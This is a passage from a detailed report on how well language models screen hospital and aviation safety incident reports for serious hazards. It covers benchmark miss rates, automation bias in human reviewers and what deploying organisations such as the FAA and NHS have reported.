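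GPT-5 was right on 97.0% of complete cases but recognised only 7.8% of the 257 ambiguous cases as ambiguous. It called 186 of them reportable, so those would still reach a person, but it called 51 non-reportable, and those would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro called 28 ambiguous cases non-reportable, and GPT-5.5 called only two non-reportable.

The roughly 1,500 reportable cases come from only 45 cards, and a model that misreads one rule may fail on every case written from that card, so these miss rates are less precise than the number of cases suggests. The table shows what the best public models could do in mid-2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since the test.

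### Missing facts and abstention

MedGemma and the two HuatuoGPT models, all trained further on medical material, almost never asked for a missing fact. Llama-3.1-8B asked at least four questions in 60% of the cases with a missing fact, but its questions were rarely about that fact. The three most accurate models asked a question in 84% to 91% of these cases, usually only one. They also asked questions in cases with no missing fact, which made up about a fifth of the cases in which GPT-5.5 asked a question.

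Results may be worse in a hospital. In the benchmark, the models had instructions to ask for a missing fact if they couldn't decide without it, and the second model answered immediately from a list. A real system would have to search a patient's record or wait for a nurse to reply.

Other tests suggest that models often fail to notice when information is missing. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers gave a model only 20% of the patient's history, the share of cases in which it recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Telling a model to ask more questions may not help. In other work the paper cites, this lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%.

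Warnings about incomplete information may have little effect on a model's answers. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, with and without a note that some details might be missing. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information". Some models readily chose it, while others kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

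Removing the right option is an imperfect substitute for a vague report, because the question still contained all its facts. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation should test a model's stated confidence before using it to decide which reports a person sees.

### Hazards in patient messages

Small models can miss far more than the best models in PSEBench did. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on 400 patient messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 with hazards such as drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 contained hazards. Three physicians set the reference labels.

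Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 (45%), but many of the misses came from the scoring. The researchers' program counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so an answer like "contact the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. With a better list of phrases, recall rose to 43% for Steerling and 73% for Qwen, which cut Qwen's misses from 79 to 39.

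Steerling did worse on the real messages, though only 12 of them contained hazards. By the original scoring, it flagged a third of the hazardous messages and a third of the harmless ones, so a flagged message was no more likely to be hazardous than an unflagged one. Qwen flagged three of the 12 hazardous messages and about 10% of the harmless ones.

Basu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that Qwen computes internally as it processes a message. The classifier separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers conclude that the model encodes information about hazards that it fails to use in its answers.

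The classifier's task was easier than it seems because most hazardous messages were invented and most harmless ones were real. A classifier that could only tell invented text from real text would score about 0.83.

If a model holds the right information, adjusting its internal features might correct its answers. The researchers tried this on Steerling with the features most strongly linked to hazards. In the physician-written messages, the best version corrected 17 of 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had detected. Adjusting random features corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, so the choice of features made no useful difference.

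A different adjustment to Qwen corrected 19 of 79 misses, leaving 60, but turned four of 65 correct detections into misses. The researchers calculated the adjustment from the same hazards they tested it on, so the gain may not hold for other hazards. They suggest instead using the classifier as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person and leaves the model's answers unchanged. An organisation could do this only with a model whose internal numbers it can read.

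### Wording, answer format and repeated runs

Constructed cases can also show what makes a model miss a hazard, because researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone. They asked five models, all now old, whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the wording became more emotional and colloquial, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5-32B.

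Because some rewrites may have changed the medical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all types of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on those cases and Qwen lost 13. Not all of these errors would be missed hazards, since the models often recommended unnecessary care.

The required form of the answer can matter more than the wording of the case. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They gave five models the same description of a severe asthma attack 25 times. When the models had to choose one of four letters, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they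 could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two models, both Claude, recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The researchers treat the wrong letters as a fault of the test, which is reasonable for a chatbot that normally answers in sentences. But screening software often needs a fixed category, and if it reads only the letter, it will miss the hazard. An organisation could let the model write its recommendation first and have a second step assign the category. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this to score the free-text answers, and the two models that assigned the categories agreed on 94.7% of the answers.

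The asthma test also shows how much identical runs can differ. Running GPT-5.2 three times in the letter format and flagging the case if any run chose emergency care would catch it about 41% of the time, compared with 16% with a single run. Repetition would probably not help with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was wrong 25 times out of 25.

A reassuring remark may also lower a model's estimate of urgency. The closest evidence comes from Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who tested models on 16 versions each of an asthma emergency and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Some versions contained an anchoring statement, a remark that can lead a reader to settle on one conclusion. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every version. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only seven of the asthma versions and nine of the diabetes versions, and its answers varied most when an anchoring statement was present.

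Negation is a likely cause of misses because many hazards consist of something that did not happen, such as an alarm that did not sound. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to ordinary prompts with their answers to negated versions. The models changed their answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In the rest, they repeated the answer that the negated prompt had excluded. In *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), a model that reads chest X-rays was right on 82% of questions overall but only 43% of those with an explicit negation. Neither test used safety reports, so the results do not show how often negation causes models to miss hazards in them.

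PSEBench cannot show whether models overlook one decisive line in a long report, because its longest complete case has only 449 words. Its cases may also lack the abbreviations that staff invent. An organisation can test how a model handles long reports and local abbreviations by using its own reports, for which it could take 100 serious ones that the model flags. It could then put the decisive sentence in a longer text or replace a key term with a local abbreviation, and count how many reports the model no longer flags. It should also rerun the unchanged reports, because some verdicts will change by chance.

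### What constructed cases leave out

Real reports are much messier than constructed ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not capture the disorder, bad grammar and private abbreviations of hospital notes. Their selection method makes this worse, because a complete case entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.2 could recover the decisive facts from the text, which excluded reports that a language model could not read properly. Their shortest case has 38 words, whereas the customers' notes about faulty cockpit displays averaged 50 characters.

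The mix of cases is also artificial. About 30% of the PSEBench cases are reportable, while severe events make up about 1% of real hospital reports. Prevalence does not directly affect recall, but the types of hazard do. Han and colleagues aimed for 25 cases per card, regardless of how common the event was. The models did worst on contaminated products and best on injuries from restraints and bed rails, so a hospital's recall could be higher or lower than the benchmark's depending on which events occur there.

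Sivanathan and colleagues propose three checks before anyone relies on simulated cases. Clinicians should be unable to tell them from real ones, dangerous cases should be as frequent and varied as in reality, and scores should predict results on real patients. Expert reviewers rated PSEBench's realism at 4.5 or more out of 5 on average, but this relates only to the first check. A hospital could start on the third check by running the same models on its own past reports and comparing the miss rates with those on the simulated cases.

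Even a perfect score would cover only the hazards in the specification. The correct classification for the nurse's spoiled medicine is "non-reportable" under Minnesota's medication rule.

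## Experiments on people who rely on automated screening

The tests so far scored models on their own. In practice, a specialist can dismiss a correct flag, and in some organisations people also read the reports the model set aside. Researchers have studied people's reliance on automation mostly in flight simulators, X-ray searches and medical diagnosis. None of the experiments involved triaging incident reports, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong in incident triage than of how often it would.

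### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,000 reports in the running example and can see which ones the model flagged. Let r be the model's recall, d the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly dismisses, and h the share of the model's misses that the reviewer catches. Together they find this share of the serious reports:

combined recall = r(1 − d) + (1 − r)h

The first term covers hazards that the model flags and the reviewer accepts. The second covers hazards that the reviewer finds among the reports the model set aside. The table shows the result per 100 hazards when r is 0.90 and d is 0.05.

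| Reviewer's handling of set-aside reports | Found among flags | Found among set-aside reports | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of the model's misses | 85.5 | 6 | 91.5% |
| Catches 20% of the model's misses | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Never reads them | 85.5 | 0 | 85.5% |

Whether this beats a specialist working without a model depends on how many hazards the specialist would find. If the specialist would find 80 of the 100 hazards, the screen helps in all three rows. If the specialist would find 90, the reviewer has to catch 45% of the model's misses to match that. Reading the set-aside pile also takes a lot of work. In the second row, the reviewer reads 9,500 reports to find two hazards.

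Even an attentive reviewer may catch few of the model's misses, because the same reports are hard for both. In the earlier example with eight very vague reports, a person who found 80 of the 100 hazards found only two of the 10 that the model missed. That makes h 20% even with full attention.

With a model this good, wrongly dismissing flags loses far more hazards than reading the set-aside pile carelessly. The organisation loses nine more hazards in every 100 if d rises by 10 percentage points, but only one more if h falls by 10 points. The two losses are closer with a weak model. At a recall of 45%, which Qwen 2.5 7B scored at first on the patient messages, the organisation would lose 4.5 more hazards in every 100 from the same change in d and 5.5 more from the same change in h.

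### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two ways of relying too much on automation. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it seems reliable, as when a safety engineer skims the reports the model set aside. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or treating the lack of one as reassurance, despite other available evidence. An engineer shows this bias if they read that a gas detector is out of action, remember last week's note about the neighbouring detector, and do nothing because the model raised no flag.

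*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both. It concludes that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.

In a classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people without pilot training steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch its engine gauges at the same time. An automated system corrected most gauge malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants, while for others it alternated every 10 minutes between correcting 14 of 16 malfunctions and correcting 9 of 16. Participants caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied but only about 33% when it was constant. When watching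 the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

A specialist who checks set-aside reports between meetings and investigations is in much the same position as the participants who had three tasks and a steady system. But a report, unlike a gauge reading, stays on the screen until someone has dealt with it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured how often people respond to events that an automated aid fails to announce. Students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that showed everything they needed to know, and some also had an aid that announced events. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the gauges. Having the aid cut the share of these events that students responded to, which is h in the formula, from 97% to 59%. The events were easy to spot,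 but many missed hazards in incident reports are not, so h would be lower in triage even without an aid.

### Misses, false alarms and rare hazards

People react differently when an automated aid misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an alarm. They distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. Frequent misses mainly reduced reliance, so students checked the system more often themselves. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

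This matters when an organisation lowers its threshold to catch more hazards. Suppose the lower threshold raises the model's recall from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms lead reviewers to dismiss 10% of correct flags instead of 5%. If nobody reads the reports the model doesn't flag, combined recall stays at 85.5%, and reviewers have more to read. The effect may be weaker in triage than in the experiment, where each false alarm interrupted another task, because people whose job is to read flagged reports expect most of them to be harmless.

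People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

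Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to a hospital's normal workload, where few cases are cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there and 12% when they read the same mammograms in a set where half the cases were cancer.

Some of the original low-prevalence effect may have come from hasty button presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the effect almost disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect persisted in harder searches of baggage images, even when people could correct themselves. The effect therefore seems real for difficult searches, as the radiologists' results also suggest.

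Hazards are far more common among the reports a screen flags (18% in the running example) than among those it sets aside (0.1%). If reading works like visual search, flagging should make reviewers more careful with the flagged reports and less careful with the rest. The low-prevalence experiments used images, and people may behave differently when reading text, but skimming hundreds of harmless reports in a row seems likely to have a similar effect.

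### Trials of people checking AI output

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received sound recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed ones.

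According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. Those who never looked at a flawed recommendation could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did look was probably larger than the overall effect. The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap of about 29 points between sound and flawed advice combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

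Experience offers some protection against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A wrong rating on this scale isn't always a missed cancer, but even the very experienced readers followed many suggestions they would probably have rejected on their own.

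*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents who read written cases. Residents at the higher level of training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias, though the sample is too small to put much weight on that figure.

Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) provides one of the most direct measurements of how many errors experts catch. Researchers planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, and with 40% of the false negatives, which are the closest counterpart to missed hazards. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Experts rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often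 recognised that the AI judge was wrong.

Suppose a reviewer of incident reports caught 40% of the model's misses and dismissed 10% of its correct flags. If the model's recall were 90%, combined recall would be 85%, lower than the 90% the organisation would get by acting on every flag. Rating a teaching video is very different from judging a hazard, so these rates could be quite different in triage.

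### Where assistance improved results

Most trials that compared people with and without assistance found that it helped. LUMS, a Pakistani university, reports a randomised trial of 58 physicians in which those using GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning and those using conventional resources scored 43%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's and criticised both. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave its opinion after them, and 85% when it gave its opinion first.

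In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those who saw a suggestion from GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

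These gains are compatible with automation bias. When a model is right more often than a person, following it improves average accuracy even if the person also accepts its mistakes. The formula gives the same result for triage, where a model with 90% recall improves on a reader with 80% recall even if the reader catches none of the hazards the model misses. The people harmed by those misses may be different from those helped by the extra detections, and an average doesn't show this difference.

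*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not see it.

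The difference suggests that some doctors followed bad advice. After adjustment, it was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. The 40% also suggests that people and models find the same cases hard, because those doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without using it.

The assistant helped most with the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points. It seemed to reduce accuracy by eight points on the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how well unassisted doctors did on the same cases. A case that those doctors got wrong by bad luck counted as hard, and assisted doctors would probably have done better on it even if the assistant had no effect, so the true contrast is likely to be smaller. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

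Breast screening resembles incident triage more closely, because cancers are rare and software determines how much expert attention each image gets. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports results from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the group where software sorted the images and 262 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists. They also did 44% less reading in the first group. The software analysed images, not text, and sent low-risk images to one radiologist instead of two. Because a radiologist still read every image, the trial supports using a model to distribute expert attention more than it supports using one to exclude cases from expert review.

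There is less evidence from everyday work with language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in working clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians with the chatbot's help from those of physicians without it. This is some evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison cannot show whether they caught its occasional errors.

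These effects probably run in the same direction for incident reports, but their sizes may differ. In the Pakistani trial with planted errors, half the cases in one group had flawed advice, and in the mammography experiment 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. A reviewer of set-aside reports would see one missed hazard in every 950 reports, which gives much less reason to stay alert. But the reviewer only has to notice that a report deserves a closer look, which may be easier than finding the right diagnosis. Models newer than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, so people will get less practice at catching them.

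### Judging before seeing the model's answer

People who form their own view first can compare it with the model's. In a trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, participants answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. Only one of 69 answers that were correct at first became wrong after the participant saw an incorrect suggestion. This is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because the trial's other figures imply that the 69 include every answer that was correct at first, even those where GPT-5 agreed. If GPT-5 was wrong as often on these cases as on the rest, participants saw an incorrect suggestion in only about 16 of the 69.

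Participants who had already committed to an answer also often ignored correct advice. They kept their wrong first answer in 93 of the 178 cases where GPT-5's was right. In triage, this behavior would increase the number of correct flags that reviewers dismiss. In the example with eight vague reports, the reader working alone finds 78 of the 90 hazards that the model flags. If the reader then rejected about half of the other 12 flags, d would be about 7% and combined recall would be 86%, still higher than the reader's 80% when working alone.

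People may also try less hard if they know help is coming. The AI group's first answers were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Chance differences between the groups could explain some of this gap, but organisations using this method should check whether first judgements get worse over time.

Everett and colleagues compared showing clinicians the model's opinion before and after they gave their own answers, and found no clear difference in overall scores. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 3 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6, and they did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. One reason may be that the model was also swayed by seeing the clinicians' answers. When clinicians answered first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with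 3% when it went first. This happened despite instructions to analyse the case before considering the clinician's input. Triage software should therefore get the model's judgement before showing it the reviewer's.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Having reviewers judge every report before seeing the model's flag also removes most of the labour saving, because someone has to read them all. An organisation could use the method on a random sample of reports, hiding the flags until the reviewer has answered.

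### Explanations and uncertainty

Explanations are a popular safeguard, but the evidence that they work is weak. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

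This suggests that triage software should point reviewers to the sentences behind its decision, which they can check, instead of writing a fluent argument. Pointing to sentences will not help, however, when the report omits the decisive fact. For the torque wrench, a model could accurately write that the mechanic noticed the expired calibration date and fetched another tool. That explanation sounds reassuring and would not remind the reviewer of the aircraft already in service.

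The evidence for showing uncertainty is somewhat better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with access to an AI system. When the system began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, although some still followed its mistakes. The method only works if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and some models repeat the same wrong answer every time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the asthma test.

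### Planted cases, manual periods and training

To counter the low-prevalence effect, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Laboratory results give some support to this approach. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. People in such experiments become more willing to report a target, so false alarms tend to rise.

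An organisation that has people read set-aside reports could do the same. Adding 95 planted hazards to the 9,500 reports would raise the share of hazards from about 0.1% to 1.1%. The procedure could follow *DeepFact* (2026), which planted errors in AI-written research reports by altering sentences, asked specialists with doctoral-level expertise to check the claims, and revealed the planted errors afterwards so that the specialists could confirm they were fair. In triage, staff must also remove the planted reports before anyone acts on them or counts them in safety statistics. If the planted hazards are easier to spot than real ones, they would mostly train reviewers to look for obvious hazards.

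Periods of manual work may also keep people alert. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to participants for 10 minutes and found that they later caught more of the automation's failures. There is less evidence that simply rotating staff helps. Cusacovich and colleagues found no clear effect of doctors' recent workload or the order of cases on the benefit of their assistant.

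Training in the weaknesses of AI is worthwhile but not enough, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and still did much worse when given flawed advice. A department could set aside regular days when specialists read all incoming reports with the flags hidden, then compare their judgements with the model's. This would keep the specialists in practice and show how well they do without the model. The organisation needs to know that to tell whether the screen is an improvement.

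## What organisations using these systems have reported

Several aviation authorities and health services have described the results of using AI on their safety data. They report hazards found, labels that staff judged correct and time saved. None of the accounts discussed here includes a miss rate for serious hazards.

### Sorting reports and finding trends

A system has a miss rate in the strict sense only if it decides what happens to each report. Experts can then check the reports it set aside and count the serious ones. Pontem Analytics' priority scoring of oil and gas observations, described earlier, meets this condition, although the published summary does not include a recall figure.

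Many of the systems in use do something other than triage. Some look for trends, such as a rise in runway incidents at one airport. These systems can overlook a trend, but they don't set aside reports that could be sampled for missed hazards. Others answer analysts' questions about a database, so their results depend on what the analysts ask.

These tools can still act as filters. Suppose an analyst asks for every report of a helicopter near a runway, and the software returns 40 of the 50 that exist. Unless someone searches another way, nobody will read the other 10. An organisation could measure recall for each question, but this would not cover hazards that nobody thought to ask about.

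### Aviation systems

The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes two linked systems. The Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP) serves the agency's staff, and ASIAS 3.0 supports joint analysis with the industry, using data from more than 200 operators. Both flag anomalies and patterns for safety experts to investigate. Analysts can also question the data in ordinary language through "Ask ASIP", which uses a language model. The FAA calls AI systems used for safety "safety-critical components" in their own right and invites other countries to help develop a common framework for testing them. However, the paper gives no error rates for the FAA's own systems.

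An earlier FAA prototype came closer to sorting individual reports. The FAA's *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024) describes a language model that places each incident report in a risk model, a diagram of the events that can lead to an accident and the barriers that should stop them. To place a report, the language model marks a series of statements about it true or false and gives a reason for each answer. Analysts then see which events are most common and which barriers fail most often.

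This prototype could have a miss rate for each type of event, which would be the share of reports describing that event that the model puts elsewhere. Errors accumulate across steps, as in the two-stage nuclear design. If a report needs five correct answers in a row and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, only about 77% of reports will end up in the right place, assuming the errors are independent.

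The FAA tested the prototype on invented reports whose positions in the diagram were known, and experts reviewed a random sample of its output. The paper gives no figures for either check. The expert review could reveal misses, but the paper recommends using the model's reasons to make reviewing easier, and such explanations can increase reviewers' trust in wrong answers.

The paper gives more detail about the kinds of mistakes to expect. The model could cause false alarms by counting aircraft as "vehicles on the runway" and the people inside vehicles as "people on the runway". It could also make assumptions about facts missing from a report. If a report did not mention air traffic control, for example, the model might wrongly judge whether controllers had noticed and corrected the unauthorised use of a runway. A wrong "yes" would make a failed barrier look as if it had worked. The paper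 also warns that suppliers can change their models without notice, and advises organisations to run a model whose version they control, even if it is not the best available.

According to Dubois in *EASA, FAA And IATA Plan Growing AI Use For Incident Analysis*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airline association IATA are also increasing their use of AI to process incident reports, with the aim of detecting safety trends.

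The FAA also works with the software company Palantir, whose Foundry tool combines data from many sources. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026), which relays a Politico investigation, puts the cost at nearly $4 million and reports that the tool analyses hundreds of thousands of records. Pawlyk (2026) reports in *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* that the FAA wants to use it to predict problems with take-offs and landings. Much of the tool's data comes from radar, weather records and aircraft tracking, so only part of its work involves reading text.

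### Hospitals and health regulators

Stanford Medicine Children's Health uses GPT-4o to list the separate problems described in its weekly safety reports, which run to about 30 pages. The Children's Hospital Association says the model listed two or three times as many problems as staff had, and that patient safety officers validated its choices 93% of the time.

That 93% is closer to precision than to recall, because the officers judged problems the model had listed. Suppose staff list 10 problems and the model lists 25, of which 23 are valid. The model may have found all 10 of the staff's problems and 13 new ones, or it may have missed four of the staff's and found 17 new ones. It may also have split some problems into parts, which would make its list longer without adding hazards.

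The hospital's team taught the model to focus on explicit statements of root causes and ignore recommendations, because early versions had treated recommendations as facts. The model could therefore miss a wider hazard if the only hint of it is a recommendation such as "check the other fridges". The team spent about 85 hours on validation. In a future round, staff could measure what the model leaves out by using some of that time to list the problems in a sample of reports before they see the model's list.

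England's national event-recording service uses machine learning for a more limited purpose. According to NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* (2024), one of its first uses was to remove identifying details from the free text, with fixed rules and human data officers as further checks. This step could hide a hazard if, for instance, the software removed a device's name because it looked like a person's. NHS England also aimed to prioritise events on more than their level of harm, but had not yet done so in July 2024. That change could help with near misses such as the nurse's spoiled medicine.

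The NHS announced a more ambitious warning system in July 2025. Health Tech World's *NHS trials AI tool to detect patient safety risks* (2025) describes a plan to scan hospital data and reports from community staff for signs of abuse, serious injury and death. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, would send inspectors where the system raised a concern. The system would triage hospitals and other services instead of individual reports, so its miss rate would be the share of unsafe services it failed to flag. To limit verification bias, the CQC would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged services.

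The NHS also planned a system to flag maternity services with unusually high rates of stillbirth, neonatal death and brain injury. These outcomes are rare, so a small unit could be dangerous for a long time before its rate was clearly higher than chance would explain.

| System | What the software does | Who uses the output | Performance figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIP and ASIAS 3.0 | Flags patterns and answers questions | FAA and industry analysts | None |
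| FAA prototype (2024) | Places each report in a risk model | Safety analysts | None |
| Foundry at the FAA | Finds recurring patterns | FAA safety staff | None |
| Stanford Children's tool | Lists and categorises problems | Quality managers and nursing leaders | 93% of its choices validated |
| England's event-recording service | Removes identifying details | National patient safety staff | None |
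| NHS warning system, as announced | Flags possible safety risks | CQC inspectors | None |

### The hazard found at San Francisco

The FAA's best-known finding concerns San Francisco International Airport, where planes used to land side by side on parallel runways in clear weather. The FAA banned these approaches on 31 March 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the ban and a runway repaving project together cut the maximum arrival rate from 54 flights an hour to 36. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Warns of San Francisco Airport Delays, Adds Safety Rule* (2026) reports that the airport expected delays of at least 30 minutes for up to a quarter of arriving flights.

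Foundry had flagged a cluster of alerts from a cockpit system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, according to a Politico report cited by FOD News (2026). The alerts were linked to incorrectly applied landing procedures. The FAA evidently took the problem seriously, since it accepted long delays to address it. *FAA Eases, But Doesn't Lift, SFO's Parallel Landing Restrictions* (Smits, 2026) reports that the agency eased its restriction on parallel landings at SFO in August by allowing staggered approaches, but did not bring back side-by-side ones.

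This is reasonable evidence that Foundry helped find a real hazard, but we can learn little from it about language models, because cockpit alerts are electronic records, not written reports. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. An FAA official quoted by The Independent said the data had "always been there" but was "siloed", so bringing the records together may have mattered more than the software that searched them.

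A cluster of alerts does not prove that a hazard exists, either. Cockpit systems often issue these alerts during routine flights, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Someone therefore had to work out that the San Francisco alerts came from a mistake in procedure.

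In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator, Hearing Before The U.S. Senate Committee*, the FAA also credits AI-enabled tools with helping to reveal the airspace system's reliance on visual separation, in which pilots look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. In March 2026, the FAA suspended the practice between helicopters and airplanes around many busy airports. The NTSB had already identified the problem. Its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists overreliance on visual separation among the causes of a collision near Washington, which the board had met to consider in January. The AI analysis may have shown how widespread the practice was, but Bedford did not say what it added to the NTSB's work.

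### Why finds do not measure recall

Recall also depends on how many hazards a tool missed, which a list of the hazards it found doesn't show. A tool that finds 20 of 200 hazards has lower recall than one that finds five of six, even though its list is longer.

The hazards a system has found do not show its precision either, unless the organisation also says how many flags were false alarms. Demonstrations have the same weakness, because an observer sees only what the tool finds. The Independent reports, for example, that Homendy watched Foundry search for hot spots live and called it "pretty impressive".

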